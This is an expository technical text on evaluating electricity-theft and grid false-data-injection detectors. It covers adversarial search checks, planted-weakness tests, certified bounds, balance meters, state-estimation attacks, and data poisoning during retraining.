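A longer search should never produce a weaker attack, and its results should eventually level off. Suppose a search finds that a thief can hide 9 kWh a day after 10 steps, 14 after 100, 15 after 1,000 and still 15 after 10,000. The tester then has some reason to stop. If the results are instead 9, 14, 19 and 25, the loss is still rising, and a longer search might find a larger one. If the result falls from 14 to 9 as steps are added, the search has a fault, because it could have kept the earlier result.

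Testers can also check an attack by removing its limits and seeing whether it then succeeds. In image recognition, this means allowing any change to the picture. In theft detection, it means letting the attacker report as much energy as they like. The attacker could then submit an honest day's readings, and a detector with a false alarm rate of 2.6% accepts about 97% of those. If the attack still gets past the detector only 60% of the time, its method of searching for readings is at fault.

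Finally, trying readings at random shouldn't beat a search that uses gradients. The convolutional and recurrent networks caught more than 95% of the random days that Li and colleagues generated, so their better attacks clearly improved on random guessing. When random guessing does win, the gradients are probably misleading, which can happen by accident or because of the defence. A directed search might also find much larger thefts than Badrinath Krishna and colleagues found by trying 50 random weeks per customer.

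### Hiding a weakness for the attack to find

A search can pass all of these comparisons and still miss the best attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct check, which is to build a weakness into a copy of the network and see whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses this known weakness, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the network is robust.

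The test was developed for image classifiers, where an attacker may change a picture only slightly. The tester generates many slightly altered versions of one picture, plus one version altered as much as the rules allow. The tester then keeps all the layers of the network except the last, and trains a new last layer to separate the most altered version from the rest. The new network therefore gives a different answer for at least one permitted picture. The tester runs the original attack on this network, repeats the process for many pictures, and records how often the attack finds such a picture. An attack must succeed at least 95% of the time to pass.

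The tester also tries random guessing, with about as many attempts as the attack gets. If guessing often succeeds too, the hidden weakness was too easy to find, but even a good attack may miss a weakness that is too small. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse. An attack fails the test if its success rate never gets close to 95%.

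The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found the hidden weakness only 4% of the time because a programming error let parts of the network change while the attack was running. With the error fixed and a longer search, the attack found every hidden weakness, and the defence's accuracy under attack dropped from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

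Another of the 11 used a separate detector to reject suspicious pictures, and the original attack had ignored that detector. This calls for an extra test, because an attack that ignores the detector can still find the hidden weakness if the detector rarely reacts to the altered pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a second version in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector rejects instead. An attack that does well in both versions must be taking account of the detector. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 99% to less than 12%.

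Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but the researchers had used it wrongly, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the hidden weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In four cases, an improved attack broke the defence but still scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement for a claim of robustness, though failing it is a good reason to distrust the claim.

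A theft detector needs its own version of this test, because a thief can change the readings by any amount and wants a low total. Suppose a search on the bakery's detector finds that 40 kWh is the least the baker can report on a 60 kWh day without being flagged. The tester could change the last layer of a copy of the detector so that it also accepts a small group of days that each total about 15 kWh, and otherwise decides as before. If the same search still returns 40 kWh, it has missed the much lower total the tester planted, and the utility shouldn't trust the first result. If it finds the 15 kWh days and random guessing does not, the original 40 kWh becomes more believable.

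### What a certified bound adds

However good the search, it can only show that a thief could steal at least a certain amount. A certified bound works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no permitted attack can do better than a stated limit. If L* is the true worst-case loss,

largest loss found by search ≤ L* ≤ certified limit

Suppose a search finds a way for the baker to hide 28 kWh of a 60 kWh day, and someone proves that the network raises an alarm for every possible day of readings totalling less than 15 kWh. The baker can then hide at most 45 kWh without raising an alarm, so the worst case lies between 28 and 45 kWh. When the two bounds are close, the utility knows the worst case almost exactly, and a better search could find little more. A wide gap means that either the search or the proof needs more work.

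Most certificates for neural networks prove only that the output stays the same when the input changes by less than some small amount. This suits images but is of little use against theft. A proof that a suspicious day stays suspicious when its readings change by 1 kWh in total doesn't cover a thief who can change them by 30 kWh. A utility would need a proof for all days whose readings add up to a low total, which is a much larger set and probably much harder to cover.

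Certified networks have also tended to perform worse. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that these networks were not yet as robust as adversarially trained ones. A common way to obtain a certificate is smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Hoque and colleagues tried smoothing on detectors of grid attacks and found it only a partial remedy.

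A simple rule can provide a certificate. The bakery's 24 kWh check guarantees, by definition, that the baker can't hide more than 36 kWh of a 60 kWh day. If the utility runs this check alongside the example's network, the worst case for the pair can't exceed 36 kWh, whatever the network does. Like any test based on readings, the check doesn't cover an oven on an illegal connection.

### The rules a utility already runs

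The main objection to these attack tests is that the fixed rules utilities have long used to flag falling consumption would catch most of these thieves. A reading of 0.02 kWh a day is an average draw of less than one watt, far below what a refrigerator uses, and even 2.9 kWh is less than a tenth of the average day in the Irish data. Li and colleagues recognized part of this problem and avoided attacks that report a constant zero, which a utility would find obviously abnormal. However, their networks classified each day without the customer's history, so they couldn't detect that 2.9 kWh was low for that particular household.

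The objection is right about the headline numbers. Nobody should conclude from a 2.9 kWh attack that a real customer could cut their bill by 90% indefinitely. But it does not follow that the network is any good. If the rule is what stops the thief, the utility still needs to know what the network contributes:

value of the network = L(rules alone) − L(rules and network together)

Suppose a customer uses 32 kWh a day and a rule raises an alarm whenever a daily reading falls below half the historical average. The rule alone limits theft to 16 kWh a day. If a search finds readings of 16 kWh that pass both the rule and the network, the network adds nothing against this attacker. If the lowest reading that passes both is 24 kWh, the network has halved the loss to 8 kWh. The comparison is fair only if the rule alone and the rule with the network raise the same number of false alarms.

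Li and colleagues didn't run this test, but some of their results are relevant. Thieves who merely scaled down their readings and reported more than 20 kWh passed the networks more than 65% of the time. They would also have stayed above the rule's 16 kWh limit, at least on an average day. Days with higher totals generally pass more easily, so a proper search restricted to days above 16 kWh would probably find readings that pass even more often. For these particular networks, then, the rule might be providing most of the protection.

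A utility also can't assume that a rule will stop an attack just because it stops the published version, as Mashima and Cárdenas found with their check on forecast errors. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a similar case in grid monitoring, where standard attacks from image recognition set off the conventional check on measurements before they could reliably fool the machine learning detector. Researchers then designed attacks that got past both.

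Some thefts don't involve low readings. A thief who shifts reported consumption to cheaper hours, as in the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, can avoid triggering a rule about falling consumption. Rules also have exceptions. An empty holiday home actually uses almost nothing for months, and a utility that doesn't want to send crews there every winter may exempt customers it has listed as vacant. The test has to include that exemption, because a thief who gets onto the vacant list is exempt too.

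## Tests in which the attack must obey the physics of the grid

The searches described so far let a thief report almost anything, as long as the detector accepts it. On a real network, other instruments measure the same electricity. If the baker uses 60 kWh and reports 3, the unreported 57 kWh still pass through the local transformer, and a meter there would record them.

Testers can attack a detector in two ways. A feature-space attack changes the numbers the model receives, whether or not the grid could produce them. If a detector uses both a customer's monthly total and daily average, the attack might lower the total without changing the average, which no set of readings could do. A physically feasible attack changes something the attacker could control, such as a meter's readings, and recalculates every number that depends on it.

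If S contains all the changes within some size limit, and F contains only those that could occur on the network, then

most damage within F ≤ most damage within S

because F is part of S. A feature-space attack therefore gives a stress bound. No feasible attack of the same size can do more damage, provided the search found the worst case. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since the worst case may be impossible. A feasible attack gives a more realistic result, but only as far as physics goes. It can still assume an attacker who knows more, or controls more meters, than any real one.

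### What a balance meter reveals

In *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain*, the balance check on a transformer raises an alarm when

transformer reading > sum of customers' readings + estimated losses + tolerance

The tolerance allows for errors in the loss estimate. The utility examines an area's customers one by one only if the area fails the check.

In the earlier example, the bakery uses 60 kWh a day and the three homes use 10 kWh each. Suppose that losses are 3 kWh and the tolerance is 2 kWh.

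| What happens | Transformer meter (kWh) | Customers' readings (kWh) | Unexplained (kWh) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 93 | 90 | 0 | No |
| The bakery reports 40 | 93 | 70 | 20 | Yes |
| A home draws an extra 20 from an illegal connection | 113 | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| The bakery reports 40 and one home's reading rises by 20 | 93 | 90 | 0 | No |
| The bakery reports 58.5 | 93 | 88.5 | 1.5 | No |

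In the second and third rows, the utility learns that 20 kWh are missing but not who took them. Detecting the theft in the third row is still an important success for the balance meter, because customers' readings alone can't reveal such a theft.

The fourth row passes because the loss has moved to a neighbour. *A Privacy-Preserving Energy Theft Detection Model for Effective Demand-Response Management* (2023) calls this a balance attack. The fifth row passes because the theft is smaller than the tolerance. A baker acting alone can hide only about 2 kWh a day, regardless of how much a neural network would have accepted. Any other thief on the same transformer uses up part of that allowance.

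A tester who has no transformer readings can construct them by adding up the honest readings of a group of customers, plus modelled losses, before altering any customer's readings. The search then has to find attacks that pass both the detector and the balance check.

Utilities can also place balance meters at several levels of the network. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues treat the network as a tree and look for the lowest meter that fails the check, which identifies the neighbourhood to inspect. Where permanent meters are missing, a technician can carry a portable one and follow only the branches that fail. They add that a failure at one meter must also appear at every meter above it, so if it doesn't, a balance meter is faulty or compromised.

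That rule doesn't cover the case where the baker shifts 20 kWh onto a customer served by a different transformer. The first transformer then shows 20 kWh missing and the second shows 20 kWh too many, but the feeder above them balances, even though every balance meter works properly. A utility should therefore investigate surpluses as well as shortfalls. China's State Grid does this, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of whether electricity data could expose hidden AI computing sites. State Grid accepts a monthly loss rate of 0 to 7% in the area served by a transformer and follows up negative rates as well as high ones.

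### How small a theft the balance can reveal

A balance check can't reliably find a theft smaller than the combined error in the meters and the loss estimate. Losses are hard to estimate from average readings because they rise with the square of the current. A current that alternates between 0 and 10 amps averages 5 amps but heats a wire as much as a steady 7.1 amps. Parshall cites a study that applied readings from 100 British meters to modelled networks, where estimates of technical losses based on half-hourly readings were 9 to 24% too low. With losses at 4% of the energy supplied, this is an error of 0.4 to 1% of the supply.

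For the bakery's transformer, that is less than 1 kWh a day. On a feeder that serves 1,300 customers using 10 kWh each, it is 52 to 130 kWh. A tolerance wide enough to cover that error would hide two to six thefts of 20 kWh. Balance meters are therefore more useful when each one covers fewer customers, but the utility then needs more meters.

Parshall found no measurement of the smallest theft that can be detected on a real utility feeder. On a much smaller network serving 525 homes in Haiti, researchers imitated theft by removing meters from the data. They could reliably detect a loss of 1.6% of the load with fewer than 2% false alarms. Parshall considers this a best case because the network was tiny and its meters' clocks agreed closely.

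The Canadian utility BC Hydro used balancing on a much larger scale. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measurement points, about six per feeder, and each feeder served about 1,300 customers' meters. BC Hydro says its smart meter programme cut theft by more than 80%, but theft had been falling since 2012, before feeder balancing began, so balancing can't account for much of the early decline.

A utility can also watch for sudden changes in the unexplained energy, since a constant error doesn't affect the size of a change. If the gap on a transformer has been 5 kWh for years and jumps to 25, the jump is informative even if nobody can explain the original 5. This doesn't help with theft that began before the utility installed the balance meter.

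### From a feeder's total to one customer's meter

The pattern of unexplained energy often helps identify who took it. If the bakery's meter records only half of what passes through it, the missing energy rises and falls with the bakery's own readings. The shape detector in the earlier comparison missed this kind of theft. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) finds thefts that leave a normal daily pattern by measuring how closely each customer's readings follow the area's missing energy. The same framework also uses clustering to find customers with unusual patterns, which covers some of the thefts that the first method misses.

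The Spanish distributor UFD goes further and estimates a ratio for every meter:

ratio = energy consumed / energy registered

*AI-Powered Fraud Detection in LV Networks* (2025), a short success story from E.DSO, the association of European distribution companies, describes UFD's system. UFD combines smart meter readings with data from low-voltage feeder sensors that cover half of its network and 75% of its customers. The system can calculate the ratio of actual to metered consumption for each customer, even when one sensor measures the total for more than 150 meters. A ratio of 1 means the meter is accurate, and a ratio of 4 means the customer pays for one unit in four.

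E.DSO doesn't explain the calculation, but a small example shows why it is possible. Suppose a feeder supplies only a bakery and a home, and ignore losses. In the first hour the bakery's meter registers 5 kWh, the home's registers 1 and the feeder sensor measures 11. In the next hour the figures are 2, 3 and 7. If a and b are the two ratios,

5a + b = 11

2a + 3b = 7

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 1, so the bakery uses twice what its meter registers and the home's meter is accurate. With 150 meters, a utility needs at least 150 hours of readings, or a little over six days. In practice it needs more, because sensors and loss estimates are imperfect.

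This calculation has several weak points that a test should cover. It assumes that a meter always under-records by the same share, as a crudely tampered one may, but a thief who falsifies messages can vary the share. It can't separate two customers whose readings always rise and fall together. If a thief adds the stolen energy to a neighbour's readings hour by hour, a ratio of 1 for everyone fits the data perfectly. An illegal connection doesn't run through any meter, so it has no ratio. *Comprehensive Data-Driven Framework for Detecting and Classifying Non-Technical Distribution Losses* addresses this last problem with a classifier trained on real past cases. The classifier uses features of the missing energy, such as its size and duration, to tell tampered meters from direct connections, and reaches an average F1 of 0.859, with each class weighted by its size.

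UFD says its system covers more than 3 million meters and generates tens of targeted inspections a week with 95% accuracy. E.DSO doesn't give the number of inspections or define accuracy. If 95% means the share of visits that found fraud, it would be far above the rates "frequently below 50%" that E.DSO attributes to methods based on consumption patterns. But a few dozen visits a week among millions of meters may cover only the clearest cases. The figure also doesn't show how many thefts the system misses or whether anyone has tried to evade it.

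### Why consistent false data leaves no trace

Grid operators make a more elaborate version of the balance check. They need to know the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect, but they can't measure everything precisely. State estimation is the calculation that finds the set of voltages that best fits the available measurements. In the simplified linear version,

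z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements and x is the state, which consists of voltage angles. An angle describes the timing of a bus's alternating voltage relative to a reference bus, and differences in angle drive power along the lines. The matrix H contains the network equations that turn a state into measurements, and e is measurement error. The best estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more precise instruments. The residual is the part of the measurements that the estimate can't explain:

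r = z − Hx̂

If r is too large, the software concludes that some measurements are wrong.

Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, where c is any change of state the attacker chooses. The new estimate is

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

rₐ = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The operator sees a false state, but the residual is unchanged, so no threshold on the residual can separate the false measurements from the genuine ones.

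In a simple example, a substation supplies two lines carrying 30 and 20 MW, with a meter on each line and a third that reads the total of 50 MW. If an attacker raises the first reading to 40 MW, the line readings no longer add up to the total. The best-fitting estimates for the two lines are then 36.7 and 16.7 MW, which leaves every reading about 3.3 MW away from its estimate. If the attacker also raises the total to 60 MW, the readings add up again.

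The balance attack on a transformer follows the same rule. The customers' true consumption is the state, and the balance meter measures its sum. A thief who can't alter the balance meter has to choose changes to the customers' readings that add up to zero.

Such an attack requires knowing the network equations and being able to change every measurement that Hc affects. Real estimators use nonlinear equations, so an attack designed with the linear ones may still leave a residual. Hoque and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the nonlinear equations exactly. On the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network, this attacker shifted one voltage angle by 4° without changing the result of the residual test. In a separate linear simulation, attackers who knew only part of the network were easier to catch than those who knew nothing, because they changed many measurements and got some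 of them wrong.

### The Oklahoma attacks

Hoque and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on random forests. For the feature-space attacks, they used the recorded traffic and electrical measurements from their comparison of data splits. That dataset doesn't describe the network, so nobody could check whether the altered features were physically possible. The attacker could change each feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The table gives macro-F1 before and after adversarial training.

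| Attack | Undefended | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Changes prepared on a substitute network | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Changes guided by the detector's answers, electrical features only | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same, with traffic features too | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Without an attack, the undefended detector scored 0.96. The attack prepared on a substitute did no better than random changes, which is one sign of a weak search. The stronger attacks confirm that it was far from the worst case. The final row is strictly a stress bound, because a real attacker could influence many of the traffic features only indirectly.

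Smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, raised macro-F1 under the electrical-features attack from 0.67 to 0.80. Hoque and colleagues report that it also raised false alarms to 9.1% of normal windows. But on one of the splits, the undefended detector misclassified about 9% of normal windows as attacks, so it is unclear how many false alarms smoothing added. Control room operators would struggle with either rate, because the detector classifies a new window every half second.

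The test of the physically feasible attack used the simulated 14-bus network and a new detector trained on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked snapshots. The attacker searched over c, the false change of state, and kept the versions that the detector scored as least suspicious. Every candidate had the form Hc, so it satisfied the linear network equations and left the residual unchanged. Macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. On a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked snapshots, a program that labels every snapshot normal also scores 0.33, so the detector had probably become useless.

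In a harder setting, some lines had no meters and the attacker had to produce a particular false state while evading the detector. The detector's macro-F1 was 0.89 without evasion, and its recall fell to 0.26 under attack. Retraining it on feasible attacks, including some found by the search, raised recall to 0.53 but lowered macro-F1 without evasion to 0.84. Hoque and colleagues don't say whether they ran a new search against the retrained detector. If they reused attacks designed for the old one, a new search could lower recall below 0.53.

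They conclude that limiting the attacker to feasible states is not enough to protect the detector, and the results support this. But the results don't show how much the limit helps, because the similar scores of 0.34 and 0.33 come from different data with different numbers of classes. Running a feature-space attack and a feasible attack of the same size on the 14-bus detector would measure the difference. The test was also generous to the feasible attacker, which could read the detector's score for every candidate.

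### What each kind of data can show

Messages between grid devices have headers, which record who is communicating, when and with what type of message, and a payload, which holds the values. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on header information from real control traffic, divided into two-minute windows. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, it caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, both of which change the structure of the traffic. It caught only 35% of attacks that intercepted messages, 32% of those in which a device impersonated another, and 11% of those that only changed a value.

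A controlled comparison on the 14-bus network shows the pattern more clearly. It used simulated traffic data and ran each detector at a false alarm rate of about 6%.

| Data used | Structural attack | Crude false values | Values consistent with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Random guessing would also achieve a recall of 6% at a false alarm rate of 6%. Combining the two sources detects every attack that either can detect alone, but does not improve detection of the consistent attack.

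### Slow attacks

Operators receive a stream of estimates, so they can look for false data over time even when each snapshot fits the equations. Hoque and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on the nonlinear version of their simulation. A temporal test forecasts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the forecast errors. A spatial test checks whether the parts of the estimated state are consistent with each other. On the 14-bus network, 27 numbers describe the state, but in normal operation they vary mainly in six combinations. The spatial test measures how far an estimate lies outside those combinations.

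They then introduced false data gradually, at different speeds. The table shows the share of 50 attacks that each test caught at each speed, including on the larger IEEE 118-bus network.

| Change per step | Temporal, 14-bus | Spatial, 14-bus | Temporal, 118-bus | Spatial, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

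A slow change defeats the temporal test because the forecast adapts to it. The spatial test responds to the size of the error, so moving slowly helps the attacker less. It also produced fewer false alarms on the larger network (1.1% compared with 6.7%), so its lead there doesn't come from a looser threshold.

But a patient attacker who wants only a small error may escape both. On the 14-bus network, the spatial test caught half of the attacks that held a constant error of 0.1°. The known way to evade a spatial test is to change many buses together so that the estimate stays within the normal combinations. Hoque and colleagues leave a full attack of that kind to future work. They therefore tried the spatial test on attacks that suit its strengths, and its 100% result is weak evidence of how well it would catch an attacker who designs against it.

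### One attack behind a good average

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors against eight attacks on a simulated 300-bus network. They used a year of hourly demand data from PJM, a US grid operator, and placed sensors at 87 buses. The attacker controlled between 10% and 100% of those sensors.

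Their own attack uses two neural networks, one that generates false measurements and one that classifies measurements as real or false. The attacker doesn't know the grid's equations or the detector, but learns approximately how power and voltage vary together from past readings of the sensors it controls. The false measurements are only roughly consistent with the physics, yet the conventional residual test missed them 83% of the time.

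The best detector's miss rate averaged 10.8% across all eight attacks, but it was 73.8% on the new attack and averaged only 1.8% on the other seven. The overall average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. If they had added eight more that the detector always caught, the average would have fallen to 5.4%, but the grid would have been no safer. An attacker can choose the method that works, so researchers should report the miss rate for the worst attack alongside the average.

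Islam and colleagues trained every detector on examples of all eight attacks, so the detectors didn't fail because the attacks were unfamiliar. Running the best detector together with the residual test would help somewhat, but between 57% and 74% of the new attacks would still pass both, depending on how many of the same attacks the two tests catch.

Tests should judge an attack by the damage it does as well as by how often it escapes detection. One of the older attacks distorted the estimated pattern of demand by 190% of total demand, compared with 22% for the new one, but the detectors almost always caught it. Islam and colleagues therefore multiply the distortion by the share of attacks missed. The new attack scores 18.7% on this measure, and the next highest scores 5.6%. Tests of theft detectors can instead measure the energy or money stolen without raising an alarm.

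### Does the measurement matter more than the model?

Hoque and colleagues conclude that what a detector can observe determines what it can detect, and that the choice of model doesn't. Part of this is a matter of logic. If φ(x) is the information a detector receives about the situation x, and an attack leaves that information unchanged, then

φ(xₐ) = φ(x), so f(φ(xₐ)) = f(φ(x)) for every model f

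A larger network trained on message headers can't recover a value that the headers don't contain or reflect. A larger network trained on customers' meter readings also can't find an illegal connection that never affected those readings, though a simple balance check might.

Detection also depends on how precise the meters are. Parshall cites a simulation of a 55-customer feeder in which a theft detector's accuracy fell from above 0.9 with very precise meters to about 0.6 with meters that can be wrong by 2%.

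Islam and colleagues' results provide a more direct test because three of their detectors came in two versions, with and without features that measure consistency with the network equations. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector in one such pair missed, averaged over the four levels of access.

| Attack | Without physics features | With physics features |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling of readings | 90% | 5% |
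| Gradients from the attacker's own substitute | 90% | 12% |
| The new physics-constrained attack | 87% | 81% |

The seven detectors without physics features missed 65% to 90% of gradient attacks, while the three with them missed 4% to 12%. Changing the features helped more than changing the model. The same features made little difference against the new attack, which approximately obeys the physics of the grid.

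These features also came from measurements the operator already had, so the improvement came from the calculation. The Oklahoma results show this even more clearly. A detector that used only residuals caught 7% of the attacks consistent with the network, no better than guessing, but the random forest that used the measurements directly had scored 0.97 on the same kind of attack before anyone tried to evade it. Calculating the residuals had removed the information that the forest used. The temporal and spatial tests likewise used the same stream of estimates and gave very different results.

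The claim is therefore right that measurements limit what any model can detect, but too strong below that limit, where the features and the model determine how much a utility actually detects. For each attack it worries about, a utility should ask which measurement would change and whether the attacker controls that measurement too. If no available measurement would change, a better network could not detect the attack, and training one would waste money.

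Measurements from outside the grid can also be useful. *Detection of False-Reading Attacks in the AMI Net-Metering System* (2020) checks solar customers' readings against sunshine and temperature, which the customers can't alter. A household that claims to export a lot of power under heavy cloud would stand out. If a household always exaggerated its generation by half, its readings would still rise and fall with the sunshine, so catching it would take a separate meter on the panels or a sensor on the feeder. UFD's feeder sensors leave out a quarter of its customers, so it still has to rely mainly on those customers' own meters.

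## Tests over time with retraining, poisoned data and thieves who respond

A test before launch measures how well one version of a utility's detector works on one period's customers, but both the detector and the customers change. Households install solar panels or replace gas boilers with heat pumps, so the utility has to retrain on newer readings, some of which come from thieves it has missed. Thieves also see who gets a visit and change what they do. Mashima and Cárdenas point out that honest customers who cut their consumption with equipment the utility doesn't know about will cause false alarms, and that the remedy is to train a new model on the lower readings. Retraining on a thief's lowered readings would help the thief in the same way, because the new model would learn to treat them as normal.

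### Fourteen days of false readings

Mashima and Cárdenas repeated their 2012 comparison of five detectors, again retraining each one daily on the past 28 days. This time, they added each day's most profitable undetected false readings to the training data for the following days, so after a week a quarter of that data was false. They ran the test for up to 14 days in three separate periods and averaged the results.

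Losses rose for every detector except the local outlier factor. That detector already allowed the largest losses, so it had the least room to get worse, and its stability is little reason to choose it. The time-series test had the smallest losses when the training data were clean, but poisoning raised its losses far more than those of the simple average. Mashima and Cárdenas explain that its forecasting model learns trends. After several days of falling readings, it forecasts a further fall, so the next low reading looks normal. A utility that relied on the single-day comparison would have picked a detector that is especially easy to poison.

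Retraining can help a thief, as the bakery example shows. Suppose the utility raises an alarm only if the day's total is more than 10% below the lowest total of the past 28 days, initially 24 kWh. The baker uses 60 kWh every day and always reports the lowest total that raises no alarm. With daily retraining, the report on day n is 24 × 0.9ⁿ kWh.

| Day | Hidden without retraining (kWh) | Hidden with daily retraining (kWh) |
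|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| 7 | 38.4 | 48.5 |
| 14 | 38.4 | 54.5 |
| Total over 14 days | 538 | 673 |

Without the 10% allowance, the baker could only keep reporting 24 kWh. Even so, these false readings would keep the limit at 24 kWh after the quiet Sunday that set it had dropped out of the 28-day window.

Mashima and Cárdenas suggest looking for the decline itself. They fitted a straight line to each customer's readings and calculated

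R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

which is close to 1 when the readings lie near the line. A falling line was not enough to identify a poisoner, since many honest customers also had one. But a falling line with an R² above 0.6 separated the two groups well. The poisoned records with a lower R² had all dropped to zero partway through, and many utilities already flag repeated zeros. The baker's 14 reports have an R² of 0.97, so this check would catch them.

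It would probably not catch a more patient baker. Mashima and Cárdenas acknowledge that a thief could poison the data more slowly, but they expect this to take much more effort and bring in much less, and they didn't test it. A decline of 1% a day lowers reported consumption by only 13% in two weeks, which would be hard to see in a bakery whose honest totals range from 22 to 66 kWh, yet it halves reported consumption in 69 days. Someone who expects to steal for years could wait that long. Their simulated thief also took as much as possible each day. A thief who planned ahead might steal less at first to steal more later, so the measured losses may be below the worst case.

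### Missed thieves who become honest examples

Training data can be poisoned without anyone intending it. When a detector misses a thief, the utility may keep that customer's readings as an example of honest consumption. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues simulated this in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, using readings from 3,000 Irish homes and the six usual theft formulas. They relabelled thefts as honest for 10%, 20% or 30% of customers and trained each detector on the resulting data.

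| Detector | Recall, correct labels | Recall, 30% poisoned | False alarms, correct labels | False alarms, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.2% | 66.8% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Feed-forward | 90.8% | 76.0% | 9.3% | 24.4% |
| Recurrent | 92.4% | 78.5% | 6.8% | 20.6% |
| Autoencoder with attention | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Average of three deep networks | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
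| The same three types in sequence | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Detectors trained on all customers' data withstood poisoning slightly better than those trained on a single customer's data. Under the heaviest poisoning, the autoencoder's recall was 80.8% with a shared detector and 76.7% with individual ones. This makes sense because a shared detector still learns from many correctly labelled customers, while an individual detector learns only from one customer's data.

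The doses are much larger than missed thefts alone would normally produce. Takiddin and colleagues justify them by noting that existing detectors miss 6% to 20% of thieves, but the share they poisoned was of all customers. If 1% of customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, only 0.2% of customers are falsely labelled honest. Real missed thieves are also the hardest for the current detector to recognise, so a small number of them could do more harm than the same number of thieves chosen at random.

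The rise in false alarms is also odd, since a detector taught that some thefts are honest should raise fewer alarms. Choosing a new threshold after each round of training could explain it. For the detectors trained on both classes, the researchers also balanced the data with artificial records before splitting off the test set, which tends to inflate scores. The 92.2% suggests that the sequential design tolerates random labelling mistakes, but the test did not include an attacker who chose which labels to corrupt. The same group later studied mislabelled training data for detectors of false data injection in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2023).

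### Poison in one year and theft two years later

In *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh kept the events in time order. They used the detector that Bhattacharjee and Das had designed for 200 Texas homes, which tracks the ratio between two kinds of average consumption. The detector learned its limits from 2014 and 2015 data. The simulated attacker lowered the readings of 20% to 70% of the meters from April to June 2014, then stole during three 90-day periods in 2016.

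False low readings pushed the detector's lower limit down, as the researchers expected, but they also pushed the upper limit up. The detector calculates a normal ratio for each day of the year by averaging across years. The poisoned readings from spring 2014 lowered that average, so the honest readings from spring 2015 looked unusually high, and the detector learned to accept high values too. One kind of poisoning therefore made several kinds of later attack harder to detect.

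The proposed defence changes how the detector learns its limits, so that extreme values count for less. If s is the distance between a training value and a candidate limit, ordinary squared error gives it a weight of s². The Cauchy loss gives it

β² × log(1 + (s/β)²)

where β sets the scale. At a distance of ten times β, squared error is 100β² and the Cauchy loss only about 4.6β². The Cauchy loss matched or beat the alternatives at limiting undetected theft, both against false meter readings and against an insider who altered the utility's stored calculations.

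More protection also brought more false alarms. With clean training data, the most protective version raised one about every 45 days. The version using squared error had an interval of 364 days, which is the figure the researchers assign when there is only one false alarm in a year. After the meter poisoning, the protective version's interval grew to 104 days because its limits had widened and it raised fewer alarms of every kind. A utility that tracks only false alarms could mistake this change for an improvement.

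### Replaying the archive with an attacker in it

To test its own system, a utility can replay a year or more of archived readings and insert an attacker. It starts with a detector trained only on data from before the replay, then repeats these steps for each day or month:

1. Give the simulated attacker whatever the threat model allows, such as the current detector or only the news of an inspector's visit.
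2. Let the attacker choose the readings to report, counting later gains as well as today's.
3. Run the detector at its real operating point and send out no more inspections than the crews could make.
4. Add the readings and inspection results to the records after the usual delay, including any wrong labels.
5. Retrain when the utility's schedule says so.

The main result is the cumulative loss. If xₜ is the true consumption at step t and yₜ the reported consumption,

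loss up to step T = C(x₁, y₁) + C(x₂, y₂) + … + C(x_T, y_T)

where C is the same cost as in the single-day test, minus anything the utility recovers. The utility should plot this next to cumulative false alarms, and repeat the replay without an attacker and with one who ignores the detector. If the loss curve becomes steeper after each retraining, the attacker is probably teaching the detector. The archive will contain some real thieves whom nobody caught, so the run without an attacker isn't perfectly clean, but all the runs share that fault.

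Retraining schedules are worth comparing separately. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) offers a useful design from malware detection, where the data also change constantly. Its 400 experiments compared a detector that was never updated, one retrained at regular intervals, and one retrained only when a separate program detected drift. The detector retrained after drift was much more accurate than the one never updated. It was only slightly less accurate than the one retrained regularly, and it needed fewer rounds of training.

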